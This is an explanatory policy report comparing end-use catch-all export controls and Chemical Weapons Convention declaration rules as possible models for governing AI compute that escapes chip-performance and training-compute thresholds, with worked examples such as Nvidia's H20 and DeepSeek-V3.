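# End-use catch-all export controls as a model for covering unlisted AI compute

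## What catch-all export controls are

A catch-all export control is a legal rule that requires an exporter to get a government licence for goods that are on no control list, because of what the buyer intends to do with them. Governments wrote the early clauses to keep ordinary industrial products out of programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The clauses supplement the lists of sensitive goods that governments publish and exporters check their products against. Those lists now include the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the old problem of how to handle goods that fall just outside a list.

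### Lists, licences and the grounds for control

Export control deals mostly with dual-use goods. The first common EU law on the subject, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994), defined these as goods with both civil and military uses. Later EU law extends the definition to software and to technology, which includes know-how such as a blueprint an engineer sends by email.

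A control list defines goods by technical specification and requires a licence to export them. The EU's list has ten categories, including materials processing, electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers, according to the summary of the current regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The American counterpart, the Commerce Control List, is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the EAR.

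A licence is the government's permission for an export. An EU exporter who applies for one must tell the national authority who will use the goods, in which country and for what. The authority can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a signed statement of end use from the customer. An individual licence covers a single end user, while a global licence can cover several products, customers and countries. The exporter must also keep records of its exports for five years.

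Governments require export licences on four grounds, which they usually combine. Control by item depends on what the product can do. Control by destination depends on the country, and the US embargo on Cuba is an extreme case. Control by end user depends on who receives the goods, so a government may publish a list of companies or institutes that nobody may ship to without permission. Control by end use depends on what the goods are for, so the same product going to the same country may need a licence for one use but not for another.

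End user and end use often coincide, but a respectable university can be the end user of a centrifuge that one of its laboratories wants for a weapons project. Guidance from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, describes a common division of labour. National systems may look to the end user when a company exports a finished product, and to the end use when it exports a component that the customer will build into something else. (The guidance is about military equipment, though licensing officers face the same choice with dual-use goods.)

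A catch-all clause controls unlisted goods on the basis of their end use or end user. Nilsson (2000), in *"Catch All" Controls*, speaking as a senior export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, explained that such controls depend on the customer and the purpose, regardless of what the product can do. He said that more than 95 per cent of US exports at the time were subject to the regulations but absent from the Commerce Control List. Licensing all of them would have been unreasonable, and under a catch-all nearly all of them need no licence. An exporter needs one only when it knows of a weapons purpose or the government has told it of one.

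### Why lists miss things

Suppose a control list covers pumps whose inner surfaces resist strong acids and whose flow exceeds a set rate. A buyer for a nerve-agent plant can order one or two pumps just under that rate, or a cheap steel model that he replaces every few months. The exporter needs no licence for any of these orders. Lowering the specification to catch these pumps would also bring in those used by dairies, waterworks and paper mills.

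Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group that coordinates export controls on missiles and drones, ran into this problem with drones. Anthony and Bauer (2004), in *Transfer controls and destruction programmes*, pointed out that anyone who wants to build a drone or arm a civilian one can use fibreglass or Kevlar, satellite navigation and small turbofan engines, all widely available for civilian use. Controls based on technical specifications alone would have required licences for much of the aerospace trade.

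A catch-all clause controls exports by end use, so regulators don't have to write a technical specification that separates dangerous pumps from harmless ones. An exporter can ship a pump to a dairy without a licence, but needs one for an identical pump if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that the pump is going to a nerve-agent plant.

*Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990) documents a real case from 1983, when the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum, an American oil company, sold Iraq 500 tons of thiodiglycol. The chemical has ordinary industrial uses and is also a key ingredient of mustard gas. The sale broke no export rule, because Belgium had no export controls on chemical compounds at the time. Neither Belgium nor the European Community had listed thiodiglycol as particularly dangerous. The Dutch firm in the deal showed Phillips documents that gave Baghdad as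 the final destination, and Iraq's stated purpose was agricultural chemicals. Belgium restricted exports of thiodiglycol only in 1984, and even then the list worked poorly. When a member of the European Parliament asked about the chemical, a Belgian minister replied that "T.D.G." stood for tertiary diglycol, which was not on the warning list and so needed no licence.

A catch-all clause alone would probably not have stopped the thiodiglycol shipment. Nobody had publicly reported Iraqi chemical attacks when Phillips made the sale, and the company insisted that it had no reason for suspicion. Its vice-president told a Belgian parliamentary committee that the agricultural chemical industry often ordered between 500 and 3,000 tons of sulphur compounds. An American government pesticide researcher doubted that farming used thiodiglycol at all, and thought that other buyers took a few tens of tons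 at a time. If he was right, the quantity alone should have worried a seller who knew the market. But a rule that depends on the exporter's awareness would have let an unsuspecting exporter go ahead, unless a government with better intelligence had stepped in. Phillips did halt deliveries as soon as it knew that Iraq was using mustard gas, before any export control required it to, but that was in 1984, a year after the sale.

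### How the clauses came about

The United States had a catch-all for nuclear purposes from the early 1980s. Nilsson explained it as a response to a gap that officials had noticed in the 1970s, when the country's control system, one of the broadest in the world, could not stop weapons makers from using common items that needed no licence. The clause did not cover chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles for most of the 1980s.

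West Germany first tried a different remedy. In August 1984 it began requiring licences for whole chemical plants and certain equipment suitable for making chemical weapons. A September 1991 White House report, included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Special Weapons* (1991), describes this rule as aimed especially at the German firm Karl Kolb and its exports to Iraq's chemical weapons complex at Samarra. Karl Kolb challenged the blocking of its shipments in court and won.

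Libya's plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, exposed the gap more publicly. A German company, Imhausen-Chemie, led the construction, which began in 1984. Nearly 30 German companies took part, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. Some shipments left Europe under false documents, but many of the sales were legal and needed no export licence at the time. Suppliers also did not always know who would use their goods. The Los Angeles Times reported in *German Curbs Unlikely to Halt Toxic Weapons* that makers of retorts, tubing and similar equipment often sold to international brokers, not to the final user.

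Governments could be just as unsure. Zanders recounts that West German intelligence believed for more than five years that Libya had a chemical weapons plant near Abu Kammash, a different site from Rabta, and officially withdrew that assessment in October 1988. He could only speculate about how much the embarrassment slowed Bonn's response to Rabta. Under any catch-all clause, a government can warn an exporter only about what it has found out.

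The United States made the Rabta dispute public in the days before an international conference on chemical weapons in January 1989, and Germany then tightened its rules. By February 1990 it required a licence to export any of the 50 chemicals on the warning list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, to any destination. In July 1990 it raised the maximum prison term for violations of its foreign trade law from three years to ten.

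On 13 December 1990, during the crisis over Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, the White House (1990) announced an Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It had three main elements: worldwide controls on 50 chemicals that can be used to make weapons, a licence requirement for any proposed export that might relate to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, and penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped such programmes. The second element extended the nuclear catch-all to missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Officials had found that Iraq was using low-grade dual-use items to make them.

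Nilsson gave a further reason for the catch-all, less connected to Iraq. As the Cold War ended, the United States was removing controls on a large scale, and the number of individual licences the department processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. On his account, the catch-all let the government shorten the list and still keep some control over the trade it had freed. Exporters complained that they could not tell which customers worried the government, so officials created a procedure for telling them, by letter or by publishing names. In the United States, such a letter is called an "is informed" letter.

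The EU's first catch-all clause followed in its 1994 regulation. The regulation's immediate purpose was commercial, because member states could drop controls on dual-use trade among themselves only if they all effectively controlled exports outside the EU. Article 4 dealt with unlisted goods in three tiers.

- If the authorities had informed the exporter that the goods were or might be meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles to deliver them, the exporter needed an authorisation.
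- If the exporter was itself aware of such a purpose, it had to notify the authorities, who then decided whether to require an authorisation.
- Member states could go further in national law and oblige an exporter to report mere grounds for suspicion.

The second tier of the EU clause differed from the American rule as Nilsson described it. American exporters had to apply for a licence if they knew, or had reason to believe, that an item was for a weapons use. European exporters who knew of such a use had to report it, and officials then decided whether a licence was required. The 1994 regulation lapsed in 2000, but its successors have kept a similar clause.

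International adoption came last. Four groups of supplier states coordinate most multilateral export controls. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes them as voluntary and non-binding, with members carrying out what they agree through their own national laws. In 2002 the Australia Group became the first of the four to adopt a catch-all. Anthony (2003) judged in *Supply-side measures* that it might not have done so if EU law had not already contained one. The missile regime followed in September 2003, for the reason the drone parts illustrate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed a catch-all in May 2003 without reaching consensus and adopted one at its Göteborg meeting the next year, according to its *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed*.

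In 2003 the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to only a narrower version. It applies to unlisted dual-use goods going to a country under an arms embargo for a military end use. Exporters must seek authorisation once the authorities inform them that the rule applies, and must notify the authorities if they are aware of the military use. Each state defines "military end use" for itself. Wassenaar is the one of the four groups that covers computers and electronics, so the weakest of the agreed clauses is the one most relevant to AI chips.

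### Chips, clusters and rented capacity

A current AI model is a set of numbers, often billions of them, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers using very large amounts of data, and inference is the use of the finished model. Both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and specialised chips can do many of these operations at once. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it by counting chips, by operations per second, or by the total number of operations a job takes.

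One chip is far too slow for the largest jobs, so companies connect thousands of them through fast networks into clusters, inside data centres that supply the electricity and cooling. Frontier training, meaning the largest training runs of the most capable models at a given time, needs such clusters for weeks or months. Instead of owning a cluster, a company can rent capacity from a cloud provider and run its own software on the provider's machines, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The company can do this from another country while the chips stay in the provider's data centre.

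Governments have long worried about the end use of computers. The White House statement of December 1990 also settled long-pending applications to export high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China. The president approved several, but only with stringent safeguards to keep the machines in peaceful civilian use. Nilsson's example of an order that should make an exporter suspicious is a high-performance computer for a small bakery.

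The pump example partly applies to AI compute. A control list can define an AI chip by its performance, but a buyer can then buy a larger number of unlisted chips, meaning those below the level at which the list's AI-chip entries apply. (An unlisted chip may still have a lesser classification.) A different approach attaches duties to any training run that exceeds a fixed amount of computation, which leaves out runs that stop just short of it. The example fits rented compute poorly, because no goods cross a border when a customer logs in.

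A computing cluster can train a language model one month and forecast the weather the next, whereas a pump in a nerve-agent plant keeps doing the same job. A chip seller may therefore have no settled end use to learn about at the time of sale. A cloud provider has a continuing relationship with its customer, but what the customer runs may be private.

Two legal models might cover the AI compute that a list of chips and a fixed computing threshold leave out. Under an end-use catch-all, a firm's duty begins when it knows what its customer intends, or when the government tells it. Under a declaration-based catch-all, every facility above a general size threshold must report itself and accept inspection, whatever its stated purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires this of many ordinary chemical plants.

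Zanders, writing while diplomats were still negotiating that treaty, thought that only a global agreement with intrusive inspection of the chemical industry could solve the proliferation problem. The thiodiglycol sale helps explain why. Under an end-use clause, the outcome would have depended on what a Belgian company and its government knew in 1983. Under a declaration rule, the Iraqi plant that received the chemical would have had to report it, which would have helped only if Iraq had joined the treaty and told the truth, or if inspectors could find out that it had not.

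## Why fixed thresholds miss some AI compute

Governments set numerical thresholds for chips, to determine which processors need an export licence, and for training runs, to determine which developers have extra obligations to a regulator, such as submitting a safety plan or reporting the run. Companies deliberately keep some chips and training runs just below these thresholds. Other compute falls below them unintentionally because AI engineering changes faster than the rules.

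### How US law measures a chip

The AI-chip entry on the Commerce Control List has the number 3A090, and it depends mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the list, contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

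MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same result for both. If the results differ, the exporter must use the highest.

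Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the same figure for the H100 and its successor, the H200, and 36,000 for the newer B200. BIS uses the peak rate the manufacturer claims, so a chip can be classified without being tested.

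The entry's other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). Only dies made with modern non-planar transistors count towards that area. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
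| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The entry excludes chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempts most gaming hardware. BIS published these cut-offs in February 2025. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describe changes affecting destinations, data-centre customers and chip factories, but no changes to the performance cut-offs.

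A chip factory often can't apply the formula, because the design belongs to its customer. BIS therefore requires factories to presume that any advanced logic chip they produce falls under 3A090.a. A factory can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer attests to the performance figures, or if the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule gave factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

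### Chips built to fit under the line

BIS first controlled AI chips in October 2022. The original entry covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a similar formula for arithmetic speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese version of the H100, the H800, likewise kept the full 15,832 TPP, while its data exchange rate dropped from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

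A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old criteria with the present paragraphs a and b. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rule used performance density instead of interconnect speed and required advance notification for a "grey zone" of weaker chips. The rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because buyers in China had been using intermediaries in other countries.

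Density matters because a manufacturer could otherwise split one large chip into several small ones, each under 4,800 TPP. The small chips would have the same density as the large one, so the second row of the table would cover them unless each fell below its 1,600 TPP floor. An H100 split into ten equal pieces would give chips of 1,583 TPP each, just under that floor, although a buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

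Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, below the cut-off of 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, below the cut-off of 3.2. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published these specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023). Nvidia lowered the density by keeping a large die but putting much less computing power on it. The H20 stayed unlisted, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government restricted it in a letter to the company.

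The table below compares the chips. The H20's specifications come from SemiAnalysis and the others from Nvidia. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
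| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

### How many H20s make a thousand H100s

A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000. An H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so a buyer would need 6,686 of them to match that total, or nearly seven for each H100. At 400 watts for an H20 and 700 for an H100, the H20 cluster would also draw almost four times as much power, before counting the extra cables and switches. Matching the total with unlisted chips is therefore expensive for training.

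However, an H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than an H100, so 838 H20s match a thousand H100s in total memory bandwidth.

For some work, a chip's memory speed matters more than its calculating speed. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte. To write each token (a small piece of text), the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H100 can do that about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 could do the arithmetic for a token, roughly 140 billion operations, more than 2,000 times a second, so its calculating units spend most of their time waiting for memory. Real services reduce the waiting by answering many users with each pass through memory. Even so, SemiAnalysis judged the H20 faster than the H100 at running language models, although the H20's TPP is about a seventh of the H100's.

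BIS controls high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c of the same entry, but that paragraph excludes memory packaged with a processor whose main function is processing. While the H20 was freely available, a Chinese buyer that needed a licence to buy this kind of memory separately could get it as part of the chip.

### Chip policy since January 2026

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its export controls and added memory bandwidth to its licensing policy. It had been reviewing applications to export listed AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. The new rule, in the Federal Register (2026), allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the National Law Review puts the MI325X's TPP at 20,919. The limits are close to the specifications of chips already on the market, and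 the B200 is well above them.

Case-by-case review doesn't guarantee a licence, and exporters must meet many conditions. They must show that the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. The total processing performance of a product sent to China and Macau can't exceed half of the total sent to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

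Several conditions concern end use. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purpose, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. It must list any Chinese companies, among others, that will rent the capacity. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass model weights (a trained model's parameters) to users that the application didn't disclose. So a Chinese buyer's chances of getting chips several times over the 3A090 threshold now depend partly on who its customers are and what the chips are for.

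The place of delivery also matters, and the rule can be stricter outside China. A company in China can have its application for H200s reviewed case by case, but BIS still presumes denial if the company wants them for a subsidiary in another country.

### Lines for training runs

The other kind of threshold counts the operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A thousand H100s running at their theoretical peak would take about 117 days to reach that total, and real clusters would take longer because they run well below their peak.

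American lines have mostly been ten times higher, at 10^26, and several did not last:

- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- California's legislature passed a bill with a 10^26 line, SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.
- The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of advanced closed models, also used 10^26. As Holland & Knight report, BIS removed that control in November 2026.
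- A later California law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027.

### DeepSeek-V3

V3, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in December 2024, fell below the thresholds for both chips and training runs. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days for the whole cluster. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the limits of the October 2022 rule.

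The report also gives the figures needed to estimate V3's training operations. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each parameter used, two to produce an answer and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, and DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of the best American models of the time.

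The 2022 rule made training harder for DeepSeek without preventing it. To work around the slower link between chips, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication, and they designed the model and its schedule to keep traffic low. The reported 2.788 million chip-hours cover only the final run, not earlier research and experiments, so the whole project took more compute than the estimate suggests. Training-run thresholds also exclude most of that earlier work, since they count the compute that went into a particular model.

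### Training across several sites

Developers can split a training run between buildings. Google reported that it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. This takes very fast connections, because chips in a normal training run exchange results after every step. *DiLoCo* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a method that needs less communication, in which each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents.

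By the same rule of thumb, that model took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Nobody had evaded anything, and a law that counts total operations would add up those at every site anyway. But the total is hard to find out, because each data centre's owner sees only part of the run.

Legal definitions can also cause thresholds to miss compute. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on large clusters, defined as machines in a single data centre with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have fallen outside that requirement. BIS avoided this gap in its November 2026 rule on rented compute. According to the National Law Review, the rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP also covers data centres connected only by digital links.

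### More capability from fewer operations

Even a developer that keeps everything in one place needs less compute each year for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, far below the EU's threshold. The estimate is based on benchmark scores up to 2023, so it is uncertain for later models.

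Developers also add capability after the main training run through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek did this with V3 to make a model called R1, and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had needed. On a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems and R1 solved 80 per cent. The EU and California both count this later training towards their totals, but adding 5 per cent to V3's total still leaves it at about a third of the EU's threshold.

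Inference is harder to cover with a fixed threshold. A model can work through a problem at length before answering, or try it many times and choose the best attempt, and both use compute after training has ended. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers shift their spending toward inference, training thresholds will become a weaker guide to what a model can do. An operator with enough chips could get results from a modest model that its ordinary users never see. Inference also makes chips such as the H20 more important than their TPP suggests.

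### The case for keeping thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds, arguing that training compute tracks a model's capabilities and risks better than other available measures, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can check it. Tests of dangerous abilities have none of these practical advantages, because someone has to build the model first and then find the right test. A numerical threshold is also easy to apply, and a small company can see at once that a law doesn't concern it. The paper accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and recommends it as a first filter, with closer examination to decide what a developer must do.

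In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. She proposed keeping compute thresholds but adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Researchers have continued to disagree about compute thresholds. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) supported compute as an initial filter. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) preferred to regulate large developers as companies, for example those that spend above a certain amount on AI research, regardless of the size of any particular model. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) argued that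 a fixed threshold eventually catches too many models. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, while a threshold set relative to the largest run to date would catch about 15 new models a year.

Chip thresholds are less simple in practice than their supporters suggest. Commenters on the 2022 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that few people could understand it and that it would require checking tens of millions of items. BIS disagreed about the difficulty but simplified the calculation. It responded to chips designed to avoid the first threshold by setting another, and Nvidia designed a chip to avoid that one too.

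How much a fixed threshold for training runs misses depends partly on what regulators can do about models below it. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. It could designate a model like V3 this way if officials knew enough about it. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power. The state's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

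## How the Chemical Weapons Convention covers unlisted chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Like export law, it uses lists and thresholds. Its three schedules list toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and plants that handle these chemicals have the heaviest reporting duties. But chemists can invent poisons that aren't on any schedule, and a pesticide factory may be able to switch to making nerve agent.

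The Chemical Weapons Convention has two rules that cover unlisted chemicals and the plants that make them. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. Under a separate declaration regime, ordinary chemical plants above a certain output must be declared and opened to inspection, whatever their purpose, so that governments know where they are.

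### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", according to the copy published by NTI, an American non-profit. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, defence against chemical weapons, and law enforcement such as riot control. The types and quantities of the chemicals must also be consistent with the permitted purpose.

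The term "toxic chemical" is just as broad. The treaty text from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs defines it as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of origin or method of production. The schedules only identify chemicals for verification, so an unlisted toxic chemical is still banned as a weapon.

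*Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon as a test of intent combined with an objective test. The objective test guards against abuse of the intent test, since anyone can claim a peaceful purpose. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of nerve agent, but it would struggle to justify a tankful.

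A recent case shows how the criterion applies to a chemical that is not on any schedule. In February 2026 five European governments announced that their investigators had found epibatidine in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who died in 2024. Epibatidine comes from a South and Central American frog, and chemists have also synthesised it since the 1990s. They hoped to make a new painkiller but gave up because the dose was too hard to control. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that carries out the treaty, said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is use of a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from a frog or a laboratory.

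The criterion resembles an end-use catch-all because both depend on purpose. However, an export clause applies to a seller and leads to a licence application, while the criterion applies to anyone who makes, keeps or uses the chemical, even without a sale, and leads to a ban. The criterion also shares the main weakness of an end-use clause, that somebody has to discover the purpose. In Navalny's case, the five governments announced their conclusion two years after his death.

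### Which plants must declare themselves

The treaty's declaration rules for unlisted chemicals cover what it calls "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). Part IX of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the full rules, which apply to discrete organic chemicals. These are carbon compounds with an identifiable name or structure, apart from a few simple ones such as carbon dioxide. They include solvents, dyes, drug ingredients and pesticides.

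A country must list any site whose plants together made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in the previous calendar year. It must also list any site where at least one plant made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. This threshold is lower because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine and mustard gas contains sulphur.

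Declaration doesn't always mean inspection:

| Output in the previous year | On the list? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals across the site | Yes | Yes |
| Over 200 tonnes of one phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemical at one plant | Yes | Yes |
| Over 30 and up to 200 tonnes of such a chemical at one plant, with a site total of 200 tonnes or less | Yes | No |

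Sites that made only explosives or hydrocarbons, including many oil refineries, are exempt. But a refinery that also made 300 tonnes of methanol would have to declare.

The rules count only chemicals made "by synthesis", so a site that only buys, stores or blends chemicals has nothing to report. Biological production is harder to classify, and states discussed "bio-mediated processes" in their 2024 consultations on inspections.

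These thresholds are high compared with those for listed chemicals. UK government guidance (2016) gives an inspection threshold of 10 kilograms a year for the most tightly controlled group in Schedule 2, which contains chemicals with limited commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, the mustard-gas ingredient that Phillips sold to Iraq, is now in Schedule 2. A plant can make 30 tonnes a year of an unlisted chemical closely related to a nerve agent without declaring it.

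The rules for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) don't cover chlorine because it contains no carbon. Yet OPCW investigators reported in January 2026 that they had reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. The general purpose criterion makes that cylinder a chemical weapon, although the factory that filled it had no duty to declare anything.

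### What a declaration contains

Governments submit the lists, so each country needs a national law that makes companies report their output. In Britain this is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that a national authority inside the department handles declarations, inspections and licences.

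A new member state must send its first list within 30 days of joining and update it by the end of each March. For each site the list gives:

- the name of the site and of its owner or operator
- the exact location, including the address
- the site's main activities
- the approximate number of plants making the relevant chemicals
- the previous year's output, as a range

Ordinary organic chemicals have three wide output ranges, with the dividing lines at 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine plants have an extra range for output below 200 tonnes.

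The treaty doesn't require the list to name individual chemicals, customers or suppliers, or to describe the equipment. A site that made 9,000 tonnes of one solvent on a single production line could report the same output range as a site that made 1,100 tonnes of forty drug ingredients in adaptable reactors. The "main activities" entry would distinguish them only roughly. Requiring so little detail protects trade secrets and limits paperwork, but it gives the OPCW little information for choosing which sites to inspect.

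### Selection and inspection

The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, pick sites by weighted random selection. The annex names three weighting factors: a fair geographical spread, what the Secretariat knows about each site, and proposals from member states. The treaty left its members to decide later what those proposals should be based on. Under a procedure the Secretariat set out in 2014, a site is less likely to be selected if it has already been inspected under another part of the treaty.

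No site can receive more than two OCPF inspections a year. Each country also has an annual ceiling on OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections combined, equal to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those two categories, up to a maximum of 20. The ceiling therefore covers a smaller share of sites in countries with larger chemical industries. A country with 20 sites can receive at most four inspections a year, enough to visit each site every five years. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and one with 1,000 could have at most 2 per cent of them inspected each year.

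The Secretariat must give the government at least 120 hours' notice. Once on site, inspectors have 24 hours unless the government agrees to more. They check that activities match the declaration and, in particular, that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there without permission. (Schedule 1 covers chemicals developed or used as weapons that have few or no other uses.)

Inspectors concentrate on the plants that make the declared chemicals. The host government may manage their access under rules that let it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors need its agreement to see other parts of the site or to read records. They may take samples and analyse them on site to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but they need consent to send samples to an outside laboratory.

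Inspectors don't have to establish intent. A plant that makes a Schedule 1 nerve agent breaks the rules whatever purpose its manager claims, unless the treaty's separate rules for permitted Schedule 1 work cover the production.

### The inspection record

The OPCW (2025) reported that 80 countries had declared 4,617 OCPFs by the end of 2024, of which 4,441 were open to inspection. The agency carried out 200 industry inspections that year, 137 of them at OCPFs. The table compares OCPF inspections with those at plants handling listed chemicals. Inspector-days per inspection are the OPCW's total inspector-days divided by the number of inspections.

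| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 9.8 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8.3 |

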